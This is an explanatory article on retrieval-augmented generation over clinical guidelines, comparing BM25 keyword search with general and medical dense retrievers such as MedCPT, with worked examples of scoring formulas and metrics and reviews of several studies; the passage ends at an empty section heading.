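# Retrieval-augmented generation for clinical guidelines: retriever choice and the evidence on accuracy

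## How guideline text is retrieved and given to a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt, so that the model does not rely only on what it learned in training when it answers. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 to give models more precise access to a particular body of knowledge and to reduce "hallucinations", the false statements that models make confidently. In medicine, the collection often consists of clinical guidelines, which are documents of graded recommendations for care issued by professional or public bodies, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in the UK or the AWMF, Germany's association of medical societies.

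A retriever scores the stored passages against the question and returns the best ones. Guidelines need one largely because of their combined length. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Matthew Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) downloaded 300 NICE guidelines with a mean length of 9,611 words. That comes to nearly 2.9 million words, while the longest prompt any model in their study could take was a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A single guideline would fit, so a system that covers only one could skip retrieval and include the whole document. The best recent comparison of the two approaches uses patient records, not guidelines. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that retrieval by meaning matched or beat very long prompts at recalling facts, while the models processed 69% fewer tokens. Letting a model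 run its own searches as an agent did not improve on that.

### What a guideline contains

Guidelines are made up of individual recommendations. In *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, NICE asks its committees to put one action in each recommendation, start with a verb where possible, and show the strength of the advice through the choice of verb. NICE uses "offer" where there is clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. Other bodies print the grade separately. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC), for example, gives each recommendation a class and a level of evidence. Its guidelines also contain many numeric thresholds for severity, eligibility and treatment targets.

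Most recommendations also carry a condition, and the condition can turn on one number. NICE's *Initial medicines* (2026), part of its guidance on type 2 diabetes, sets the first treatment for people with kidney disease by their eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, in ml/min/1.73 m²:

| eGFR | First treatment | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | Modified-release metformin and an SGLT-2 inhibitor | Offer |
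| 20 to 30 | Dapagliflozin or empagliflozin (both SGLT-2 inhibitors), and a DPP-4 inhibitor | Offer |
| Below 20 | A DPP-4 inhibitor | Consider |

The three recommendations share most of their words, and a reader who picks the wrong one will get the wrong drug advice. The same page also repeats one sentence, on what to offer when a patient cannot take metformin, word for word under the headings for no relevant comorbidities, heart failure and obesity, so only the heading shows which patients it concerns. Long accounts of the committee's reasoning separate the recommendations, and these repeat the same drug names and thresholds but are not advice.

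Software that extracts text from a PDF can turn a table into disconnected words and numbers. This can be a problem for guidelines on infections, which may put the choice of drug, dose, duration and route in a prescribing table. Some teams therefore rebuild tables by hand. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, a study of hepatitis C advice, describes converting graphical tables of drug interactions into text lists. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, encoded by hand every table, figure and box they used from four ESC guidelines and checked each against the original.

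Some answers are not in the guideline. NICE tells committees to link to other guidelines instead of repeating them, and normally leaves doses, monitoring and contraindications to the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines. A collection of NICE guidelines may therefore have no correct passage for a question about a dose, but a retriever set to return five passages will still return five.

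Guideline text also goes out of date. NICE can amend single recommendations, alter cross-references and make small editorial changes at any time, and it withdraws the old guideline when it publishes a full update. The changes can be large. On 18 February 2026, NICE announced a change in the first treatment for most patients with type 2 diabetes, from metformin alone to metformin plus an SGLT-2 inhibitor (*Major changes to type 2 diabetes treatment could save thousands of lives*). A model whose training ended before then will tend to give the older advice, and so will a retrieval system whose operators have not reloaded the text. Masimov and colleagues reviewed 606 claims that an automatic checker had flagged as contradicting the cardiology guidelines, and attributed 37 of them to a mismatch between versions.

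### One question, step by step

Suppose a doctor types, "Which medicines should I start for a 70-year-old with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 25?" The answer is in the middle row of the table above.

Before a system can retrieve guideline text, someone has to split the guidelines into chunks, passages that the system can index and retrieve separately. This is necessary because many retrievers accept only a few hundred tokens and ignore the rest. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions that fall outside guidelines, one widely used retriever returned the correct document among its first ten results for 66.0% of questions when every document was truncated at 512 tokens, and for 86.7% when the documents were split into overlapping chunks.

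Where to split a guideline into chunks is a matter of judgement. Lewis and colleagues split at headings first, then divided any chunk over 600 tokens with an overlap of 50 and merged any under 200 with its neighbour, which produced 10,195 chunks. Masimov and colleagues built two versions of their collection, one that kept each recommendation table whole (525 chunks) and one that gave every recommendation its own chunk with its class and level attached (1,035). Large chunks surround the relevant line with many others, while small ones can lose the heading that identifies whom the line applies to. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* compared four methods on 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery, with everything else held constant, and found that splitting by a fixed number of characters did worst. The sample is small,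 but the result is what one would expect from the way guidelines are structured.

Next comes indexing. For sparse retrieval the index records which words each chunk contains. For dense retrieval a neural network converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, made so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The four embedding models in the NICE study produce lists of between 1,024 and 3,072 numbers. When the doctor's question arrives, the same network converts it too, and the system compares the two lists, usually by cosine similarity:

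cos(q, c) = (q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question, c is the embedding of the chunk, n is the count of numbers in each, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²). The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and the question were (0.6, 0.8), a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a chunk at (1, 0) would score 0.60. All three embeddings have length 1, so dividing by the lengths doesn't change the scores. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 in advance so that they only need to compute the sum of products.

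The system scores every chunk, sorts them and keeps the top k. For the doctor's question, chunks on hormone replacement therapy will rank far down the list. The chunks for an eGFR above 30 and below 20 will rank much higher because they cover the same disease, test and drugs, and one of them could easily outscore the right chunk. If k is large enough, the right chunk will still be included. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) used k = 5 in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, a study of two German guidelines on stroke and narrowed neck arteries. They reasoned that more chunks might capture more of the relevant text but would cost more and could bring in irrelevant or contradictory passages that confuse the model.

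Retrievers score chunks in different ways. Sparse retrieval, usually done with BM25, counts the words that the question and chunk share and gives rare words more weight. Medical dense retrievers, such as MedCPT, produce embeddings with a network trained on biomedical writing or searches. General-purpose embedding models are trained on text of all kinds. Some are free to download, and companies such as OpenAI and Voyage AI sell access to others. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides dense retrievers into five types, but the main debate is about medical versus general training.

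Hybrid retrieval runs a sparse and a dense search side by side and merges the results. The merging step, called fusion, commonly uses only ranks. It gives each chunk a score for its place in each list, with higher places scoring more, and adds the scores. This avoids comparing a BM25 score with a cosine, which are on different scales. A reranker can then reorder the first results. An embedding model converts each chunk before the question is known, whereas a reranker processes the question and one chunk together and scores how well the chunk answers the question. In the example, a reranker is more likely to account for the fact that 25 lies between 20 and 30. It is also much slower, so systems apply it only to the few dozen or so chunks that the first search returns.

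The last step before the model answers is to build a prompt from the doctor's question, the chosen chunks and some instructions. Lewis and colleagues told the model to use only the NICE text in the prompt, to reproduce any relevant tables, and to reply that it had found no relevant guidelines if the text did not contain the answer. If every step has worked, the model writes that the doctor should offer dapagliflozin or empagliflozin together with a DPP-4 inhibitor. Masimov and colleagues instead had the model answer first, without any guideline text, and then retrieved chunks to check each claim.

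### Scoring the retriever

The studies often use two measures. Recall@k is the share of questions for which the correct passage is among the first k results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is 1 divided by the rank of the correct passage, averaged over questions.

If a retriever handles three questions and ranks the correct passages 1st, 4th and 12th, its recall@1 is 1/3 because only one passage came first. Recall@5 and recall@10 are both 2/3, and recall@15 is 1. The MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 1/12) / 3, or about 0.44.

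Recall and MRR respond to different changes in ranking. Moving the passage at rank 12 up to rank 6 raises recall@10 from 0.67 to 1, but MRR only from 0.44 to 0.47. Moving the passage at rank 4 up to rank 2 instead raises MRR to 0.53 and leaves recall@5 and recall@10 unchanged. For a system that gives the model five chunks, recall@5 is the most relevant measure because it is the share of questions for which the model receives the right text.

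Both measures require someone to decide beforehand which passage is correct. Researchers often do this with a known-item test, in which a language model writes a question from a passage and only that passage counts as a hit. The NICE and German studies both used this test.

### Where an answer can go wrong

High recall does not guarantee a good answer, because the model must still use the retrieved text and answer correctly. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts judge separately what the retriever found, which of it the model used, and whether the answer was factual and complete. A system can fail at any of these three stages, and the doctor's question can illustrate each failure.

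The retriever may miss the relevant passage. The five chunks might include the advice for an eGFR above 30 and several paragraphs of committee reasoning, but not the recommendation for 20 to 30. The model may then suggest metformin, which people with an eGFR below 30 cannot take. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* holds that no model, however sophisticated, can make up for a document the retriever has missed. That is too strong as a general claim, since the model may know the answer from training, but it is closer to the truth when the prompt forbids the model to use anything except the retrieved text.

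The model may not use the relevant passage even when the retriever finds it. For example, the right recommendation may be fourth of five retrieved passages, and the model may base its answer on the other four or on what it learned in training. Kim and colleagues found this to be common. GPT-4o used 49% of the relevant passages in its prompt, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B used 28%.

The model may also use the retrieved passage but get it wrong. For example, it may write "consider" where NICE has "offer", or name canagliflozin, an SGLT-2 inhibitor but not one of the two NICE recommends at this level of kidney function. Lewis and colleagues give an example of how easily this can happen. The question is whether to consider a clot-dissolving treatment for someone whose symptoms have lasted a month, and the matching recommendation covers people with symptoms for less than 14 days. The retriever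 has found the right passage, but a model that overlooked the time limit would give the opposite of the guideline's advice.

In the German study, one of the researchers reviewed all 50 wrong answers that four models had given with retrieval. The researcher traced 40 to the retriever, 8 to faulty reasoning (for instance, a misread age limit for a skull operation) and 2 to the phrasing of the question. All four models worked from the same retrieved chunks, so the 40 probably come from a smaller number of separate misses. Even so, Vach and colleagues concluded that efforts to improve the system should focus on retrieval.

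Researchers disagree about which retriever to use. In one test, BM25, a method from the 1990s, outperformed every embedding model, but Lewis and colleagues found that it performed much worse than all the embedding models they tested on the NICE guidelines. Other researchers argue that clinical language calls for a retriever trained on medical text or a combination of methods.

Studies also disagree on whether retrieval improves clinical answers. Vach and colleagues tested only one model both with and without guideline text in the prompt, and it gave nearly three times as many correct answers with the text. Kim and colleagues used patients' questions, exam-style cases and a much broader collection of sources, and found that retrieval made answers slightly less factual and less complete.

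## The case for keyword search

One argument for keyword search is that guidelines use distinctive terms. A recommendation about alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, nearly always uses that word, and most other passages in the collection do not, so a doctor who types "alteplase" rules out most of the wrong passages. An embedding records roughly what a passage is about, so it can fail to separate the many guideline passages on nearly the same topic. BM25, a common keyword-ranking formula, also takes little compute, needs no training, and produces scores that anyone can check with a calculator.

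### How BM25 scores a chunk

BM25 gives a chunk points for each word it shares with the question and adds them up. The formula has several variants. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, a fast implementation for the programming language Python, uses by default the one from the search library Lucene:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) / [f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

IDF(t) = ln[(N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) + 1]

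The sum runs over the words t in the question Q. f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in chunk D, |D| is the length of the chunk, and avgdl is the average chunk length. N is the number of chunks in the collection, and n(t) is the number that contain t. The operator chooses k₁ and b.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. The German study of stroke and narrowed neck arteries had 770 chunks. In a collection of that size, a word that occurs in 4 chunks has a weight of ln(766.5 / 4.5 + 1), or about 5.14. A word that occurs in 500 chunks has a weight of ln(270.5 / 500.5 + 1), or about 0.43. The added 1 keeps every weight above zero. Without it, the common word would have a weight of −0.62, and a chunk would lose points for containing a word from the question.

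The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and length. In a chunk of average length, with k₁ at 1.5, a word that occurs once adds 0.40 of its weight to the score, one that occurs twice adds 0.57, and one that occurs ten times adds 0.87. No number of repetitions adds the full weight. This effect is called saturation, and a lower k₁ makes it set in sooner. Long chunks have more chances to contain any given word, so the setting b, between 0 and 1, controls how far the formula corrects for length. With b at 0.75, a single occurrence adds 0.28 of the word's weight in a chunk of twice the average length and 0.52 in one of half the average length.

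If a question contains both of the words above, a chunk of average length that has the rare word once scores 5.14 × 0.40, or 2.06. A chunk that has only the common word scores less than 0.4, even if that word appears ten times.

Keyword search settings usually make little difference. Lù tried three pairs of values on 15 public test collections, and the average score ranged from 39.7 to 41.1 out of 100, although the score on one collection ranged from 48.1 to 63.8. Reducing words to their stems, so that "stents" matches "stent", added about one point on average.

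### Why it might suit guidelines

Dense retrievers learn from examples, and names that were rare in training may get poor embeddings. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that the dense models of the time did particularly badly on rare names. Vach and colleagues suggest that dense models may similarly struggle to represent the meaning of medical words, many of which are missing from their vocabularies, whereas BM25 simply looks for the word. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by comparing questions with and without rare terms.

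*Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) gives examples of the effect in medical text. BM25 retrieved a document on the exact drug named in a claim where dense retrieval missed it. For a claim about capsaicin and neck pain, both methods returned documents on capsaicin, but only BM25's was about neck pain. Overall, though, dense retrieval led to better fact-checking in all but one comparison.

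Drug labels are closer to guidelines, since both are formal documents full of drug names and doses. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, tested retrievers on 700 labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. On questions that a single section could answer, BM25 had a recall@1 of 0.558, against 0.423 and 0.220 for two dense models. At recall@10 the better dense model was close to BM25, at 0.750 against 0.797. Both dense models were small, so the test does not show how BM25 compares with current commercial embedding models.

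*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that embeddings of a fixed length cannot represent every possible combination of top results. BM25 in effect has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, so it can represent far more combinations. The paper illustrates this with 50,000 invented profiles listing what people like, using questions such as "who likes Hawaiian pizza?" BM25 came close to a perfect score, while leading embedding models struggled to place 20% of the right profiles in their first 100 results.

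The mathematical limit probably does not matter much for guidelines. By the paper's extrapolation, embeddings of 1,024 numbers could at best return any pair of documents as results from a collection of about 4 million, and a guideline collection has only a few hundred or a few thousand chunks. It is more worrying that the models also failed on a version of the test with only 46 profiles, because the limit cannot explain that failure.

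The case for keyword search is weaker for thresholds than for drug names. BM25 matches a number only when the question and the chunk both contain it. Doctors usually have a patient's value rather than the guideline's cut-off, and the 25 in "eGFR of 25" adds nothing to the score of a chunk about an eGFR of 20 to 30. Some software also discards certain numbers before scoring. Lù's software keeps only strings of two or more letters or digits, so it reduces "4.5 hours" to "hours" and "SGLT-2" to "SGLT".

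The practical advantages of keyword search are easier to establish. BM25 needs no neural network, and software can calculate each word's score in each chunk when it builds the index, so it only has to add up scores when a question arrives. Lù's implementation handled between 12 and 1,196 questions a second on free hardware, depending on the collection. In *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a BM25 search of PubMed abstracts took about 82 milliseconds, and the reranker that followed used the most computation.

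*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out that an operator can also inspect the index before running a search, to see whether a word occurs in the collection, how many documents contain it and how much weight it carries. If BM25 returns the wrong recommendation, the operator can see which words were responsible, whereas the cosine similarity between two 1,024-number embeddings does not show this.

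Vach and colleagues add that a hospital can run BM25 on its own computers and so avoid sending sensitive data to an outside company. That is a good reason to prefer BM25 to OpenAI's embeddings, but not to bge-m3, the best embedding model in their test, which is free to download and can also run locally.

### The German neurovascular study

The strongest evidence for BM25 on guideline text comes from Vach and colleagues, who tested answers first and compared retrievers afterwards. They split the carotid artery guideline into 490 chunks and the stroke guideline into 280. They give the maximum chunk size as 1,024 characters but also put five chunks at about 4,000 tokens, which would fit a limit of 1,024 tokens better.

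To test the system's answers, a neuroradiologist and a radiologist wrote 85 questions in German. The system retrieved five chunks for each question with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and passed them to four language models. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, also answered without retrieval. The same neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated an answer "inaccurate" if it was incomplete or confusing but unlikely to lead to harm, and "wrong" if it was false, critically incomplete, potentially dangerous or irrelevant.

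| Model | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no retrieval | 17 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 23 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 48 | 22 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55 | 17 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 16 | 9 |

Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 20.0% correct to 57.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval scored highest, at 70.6%, but the differences among the four models with retrieval were not statistically significant. All four scored significantly higher than GPT-4o-mini without retrieval (p < 0.001). The models date from 2024, so the 20.0% is a poor guide to how a current model would score without retrieval.

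Retrieval errors accounted for 80% of the wrong answers overall, and the share was similar for every model, from 11 of 15 for Mixtral to 8 of 9 for Claude. Vach and colleagues describe several kinds of retrieval error. Some chunks were too unspecific, so the answer confused endarterectomy (surgery to clear the artery) with stenting (propping it open from inside). Some tables had become unreadable, and some answers were scattered across the guideline. BM25 might help with the first kind, because "endarterectomy" and "stenting" are different words even when the passages around them are similar. It can't repair a table that the software has already garbled. The analysis covers only the 50 wrong answers and leaves out the 78 that the raters called inaccurate.

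The team found that retrieval was the main problem, so they compared five retrievers in a known-item test. They drew 384 chunks at random and had Llama 3.1 405B write the questions.

| Retriever | Recall@5 | 95% confidence interval | Difference from BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 82.0% | 77.9–85.5% | |
| bge-m3 | 78.4% | 74.0–82.2% | Not significant |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 74.7% | 70.2–78.8% | Not significant |
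| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 70.1% | 65.3–74.4% | p < 0.001 |
| distiluse (multilingual) | 34.1% | 29.6–39.0% | p < 0.001 |

### Doubts about BM25's lead

BM25 beat bge-m3 by 14 questions out of 384, which could easily be chance. It beat OpenAI's large model by 28 questions. A simple test of that difference alone gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02, which most researchers would call significant, but five retrievers make ten pairs, and the team rightly corrected for the number of comparisons. So BM25 kept up with the two best embedding models on German text, and whether it is better than them remains open. Its recall@5 on the NICE guidelines was almost the same as on the German text, at 80.6%, but the best embedding model there reached 96.2%.

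The way the team produced the questions is a bigger problem. Llama generated each question from the chunk itself, so it could reuse the chunk's words, which favors BM25 because it ranks text by matching words. *FormBench* (2026) acknowledges the same effect in a test on patents, where BM25 far outscored four commercial embedding models, as expected given that the questions were written from the passages and shared their wording. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* likewise attributes a near-perfect BM25 score to rare medical terms shared by the questions and their target documents.

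Researchers can reduce the overlap in wording between generated questions and their source text. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) filtered out questions that shared too many runs of words with the source, and also paraphrased the questions. Vach and colleagues describe neither step.

Rewording does not always remove BM25's advantage, however. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a study of company documents, BM25 scored 63.9% on about 150 paraphrased questions and dense retrieval scored 51.8%. The paper attributes the gap to precise terms in the questions and to decoys in the collection that were similar in meaning but factually wrong. Neighbouring recommendations for different patients may act as similar decoys in guidelines, so BM25's lead in the German study may be partly real. Measuring how much of that lead is real would require a test with questions that doctors wrote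 without looking at the text.

Vach and colleagues never ran BM25 on the 85 expert questions from their first experiment. All the answers with retrieval relied on OpenAI's large model. If BM25's full advantage of 7.3 percentage points carried over, it would have retrieved the right chunk for about six more of those questions. This is a guess because the experts' questions may use different words from the guideline or need more than one chunk. Even with the right text in its prompt, a model can still answer incorrectly.

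### Synonyms and lay wording

BM25 does not account for synonyms. Suppose a patient's daughter asks, "Can my father have the clot-busting drug for his stroke?" The right chunk recommends "thrombolysis with alteplase" and mentions stroke once. The only useful word it shares with the question is "stroke", and if 500 of the 770 chunks contain that word, the match adds 0.43 × 0.40, or 0.17, to its score. A chunk on swallowing tests that mentions stroke three times scores 0.29 and ranks higher. If a doctor had asked about "thrombolysis for stroke", the right chunk would have scored much higher, because "thrombolysis" would add 1.09 even if 50 chunks contained it.

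German makes keyword matching harder because it joins nouns together. "Karotisstenose" and "Stenose der Karotis" both mean a narrowing of the carotid artery, but basic keyword software treats the compound as a single word that matches neither "Stenose" nor "Karotis".

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* tested how synonyms affect retrieval from invented profiles. Replacing the items in the 46-profile version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", reduced BM25's score by more than 89% and that of the embedding model Qwen3 by 38.9%. This is close to a worst case, because each question depended on a single item.

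Short passages cause similar trouble. In *MedAI* (2025), a system for questions about treatments searched descriptions of software tools, each at most two sentences long. BM25 did worse than the dense retrievers because the descriptions contained so few words to match. Guideline collections with one recommendation per chunk may have the same problem.

Longer questions give BM25 more words to match. *When Cases Get Rare* used questions of one or two paragraphs, in which a language model had replaced medical terms with equivalents and changed details such as the patient's age. BM25 still ranked the right case report first for 56.0% of them, ahead of bge-m3 at 51.0% but behind another general-purpose model, BGE-large, at 64.3%.

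One remedy is to add the missing words before the search. The system in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* does this by combining the original question with extra terms in a single weighted BM25 search. It could add "thrombolysis" to the daughter's question and use the index to confirm that the guideline contains the word. But having a language model suggest the terms would give up some of BM25's speed and simplicity.

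## The case for retrievers trained on medical text

A dense retriever can match "clot-busting drug" to "thrombolysis" if training has brought the embeddings of the two phrases close together. People who favour medical retrievers argue that training on ordinary text exposes a network to too little clinical language. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *MedCPT*, argue that dense retrievers trained on general datasets do not carry over well to specialised fields. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, a study at a large German hospital, says that most embedding models were trained on public English text rather than real clinical documents, which contain abbreviations and specialist terms.

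*CardioEmbed* (2025) describes the most specialised model, which was trained on cardiology textbooks. It retrieved cardiology text with 99.60% accuracy, 15.94 percentage points higher than MedTE, a model trained on many kinds of medical text. The paper credits both the base model and the cardiology training, so the training explains only part of the gap.

A model "trained on medical text" may have been trained to fill in missing words in medical articles or to match medical questions to the passages that answer them. Only the matching training teaches retrieval directly, and several well-known medical models lack it.

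### How BERT turns a passage into one vector

Many medical retrievers are based on BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens and gives each token a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the standard version. It then updates these vectors in 12 successive layers. Each layer adjusts every token's vector based on the others, so "stroke" ends up with one vector in "stroke unit" and another in "stroke volume".

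A retriever needs one vector for the whole passage. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) describes two common ways to get it. One is to average the vectors of all the tokens, so a passage of three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) gets (1, 1). The other is to keep only the vector of a special marker that BERT places in front of every text.

BERT was trained mainly to predict hidden words from the words around them, such as the missing word in "Offer alteplase to people with acute ischaemic ___". BioBERT continued this training on PubMed abstracts and full articles, and ClinicalBERT continued it on hospital notes. This should make a network better at predicting medical words, but it doesn't train the network to place a question's vector near its answer's. BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another, but it processed both sentences together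 rather than comparing two separate vectors.

Reimers and Gurevych tested how well BERT's vectors reflect meaning by checking whether their cosine similarities ranked sentence pairs in the same order as human similarity ratings. Across seven datasets, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.8, where 100 is perfect agreement, and the vector for BERT's [CLS] marker scored 29.2. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, scored 61.3. BERT reached 74.9 after less than 20 minutes of further training on about a million labelled sentence pairs.

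One likely reason for the poor scores is that BERT's vectors point in similar directions. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) computed the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In BERT the average was above 0 in almost every layer, which means the vectors occupy a narrow cone. In the last layer of OpenAI's GPT-2, the average was close to 1.

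Suppose, for example, that the second number in a vector represents the meaning, and that two passages with opposite meanings have the vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their cosine similarity is −1. If the network also puts a 10 in the first position of every vector, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their similarity rises to 99/101, or about 0.98.

A retriever can still rank passages correctly despite crowding, because the right passage only has to score higher than the others, even by 0.001. But gaps that small can easily come from something other than meaning, such as the length of a passage or its common words. Crowding may also be only part of the reason BERT's sentence vectors performed so badly. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) noted that researchers did not yet understand this poor performance well.

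### Contrastive training

Contrastive training gives a network direct practice at matching. The training data are pairs, such as a question and the passage that answers it. The software takes a batch of pairs and, for each question, treats the passages from all the other pairs as wrong answers. It then computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

L = −ln { exp(s₁/τ) / [exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)] }

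Here s₁ is the similarity between the question and its own passage, s₂ to s_N are its similarities to the other passages in the batch, and τ, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies the differences between them. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, as s₁ increases relative to the other similarities. Khodadad, Astaraki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine*, trained MedTE with this loss, using cosine similarity and batches of 1,024 pairs, so each question had 1,023 wrong passages.

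Take a batch of three pairs, a temperature of 0.05 and the question "Can my father have the clot-busting drug for his stroke?"

| Passage | Similarity before training | Similarity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Thrombolysis with alteplase (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Swallowing tests after stroke | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Treatment of asthma | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| **Loss** | **0.71** | **0.02** |

Dividing the similarities from before training by 0.05 gives 16, 15.6 and 15. The fraction is e¹⁶ / (e¹⁶ + e¹⁵·⁶ + e¹⁵), or 0.49, so the loss is −ln(0.49), or 0.71. After training, the fraction is 0.98. The correct passage's similarity did not change, so the loss fell only because the wrong passages moved away. *SimCSE* (2021) shows that this pushing apart also spreads out vectors that had clustered in a cone.

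Most wrong passages in a random batch are easy to reject, like the one on asthma. Guidelines are harder because the recommendation for an eGFR above 30 closely resembles the one for 20 to 30. Developers can train a model to tell such passages apart with hard negatives, wrong passages that resemble the right one. The MedEmbed models, a free family of medical embedding models, were trained on PubMed text with hard negatives. In *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval*, Khattab, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write new hard negatives that kept the question's topic and wording but either did not answer it or contradicted the right passage. These helped small models most, though the gains were modest. The smallest model's average retrieval score rose from 0.591 to 0.600 on a scale from 0 to 1.

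### MedCPT

Contrastive training needs many pairs of queries and relevant articles, and few medical datasets are large enough. Jin and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health took their pairs from the search logs of PubMed, the agency's article search engine. They counted an article as relevant to a query if the person searching clicked on it. The logs for 2020 to 2022 contained 167 million different queries. Removing searches for authors and journals left 87 million queries and 255 million query-article pairs.

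MedCPT uses one encoder for queries and another for articles. Both start as copies of PubMedBERT, a BERT-type model trained on PubMed text, and their weights then diverge during training. Separate encoders make sense because a query is usually a few words long, while the article encoder receives a title and an abstract. MedCPT scores an article by the dot product of the two vectors, without dividing by their lengths as cosine similarity does.

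The loss differs from the one above in three ways. It has no temperature, it also runs from each article to the queries in the batch, and it gives more weight to pairs with more clicks. The weight is proportional to log₂(clicks + 1), so a pair with seven clicks counts three times as much as a pair with one. MedCPT takes its passage vector from the marker, which did badly in untrained BERT. But according to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), the marker's vector does almost as well as the average once a model has trained on sentence pairs.

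The package also includes a reranker, trained on 18.3 million pairs from queries that were more than simple keywords. The wrong articles used in training came from the retriever's own top results.

Jin and colleagues tested MedCPT on the five biomedical tasks in BEIR, a benchmark that measures how well retrievers handle collections they were not trained on. BEIR's usual measure is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. When only one document is relevant, the score is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if that document is in the first ten and 0 otherwise, so first place scores 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5.

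| Task | BM25 | MedCPT retriever | MedCPT with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (questions about COVID-19) | 0.656 | 0.697 | 0.709 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and health) | 0.325 | 0.340 | 0.355 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.465 | 0.332 | 0.553 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.665 | 0.724 | 0.761 |
| SciDocs (related papers, all sciences) | 0.158 | 0.123 | 0.172 |
| **Average** | **0.454** | **0.443** | **0.510** |

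The average of 0.510 was the best in the comparison, but it depended on the reranker. MedCPT's retriever alone scored slightly below BM25. BM25 with a small general-purpose reranker reached 0.497, so the full medical system beat a comparable general one by about 0.01.

MedCPT was still an advance in 2023. Its retriever, with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had a higher average score than all four sizes of Google's general-purpose GTR, the largest of which had 4.8 billion. Contrastive training had an even larger effect. PubMedBERT without it scored between 0.004 and 0.059 on the four tasks it was tested on.

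General-purpose models have since overtaken MedCPT on these tests. *BioHiCL* (Lan, Zheng and Kilicoglu, 2026) reports averages for four of the five tasks, leaving out BioASQ. MedCPT's retriever scored 0.471 and BGE-base, a general-purpose model of about half the size, scored 0.529. BMRetriever-1B, a newer medical retriever, scored 0.531 but has about ten times as many parameters as BGE-base.

### PubMed searches as preparation for guidelines

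MedCPT's training should help with guidelines. PubMed abstracts use much of the same vocabulary, including the names of drugs, diseases and tests. Many searchers are presumably doctors or researchers. A click can also link different terms for the same condition, as when someone searches for "heart attack" and opens an article on myocardial infarction.

A retriever probably learns less than that from most of the pairs. Jin and colleagues classed 79 million of the 87 million queries as keyword queries, meaning that the query was a single word or that every clicked article contained it in full. BM25 can already match those queries. A click is also weak evidence that an article answers a question, because people click on titles that look promising.

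Guideline chunks also look different from PubMed articles. An abstract summarises a study under a descriptive title, whereas a recommendation may be one sentence under a heading that specifies who it applies to. MedCPT also had little training in telling near-identical texts apart, because the wrong articles in its training batches were close to a random sample. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. In a guideline search for dapagliflozin, the same weakness could rank advice on canagliflozin first.

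### Later tests on clinical questions

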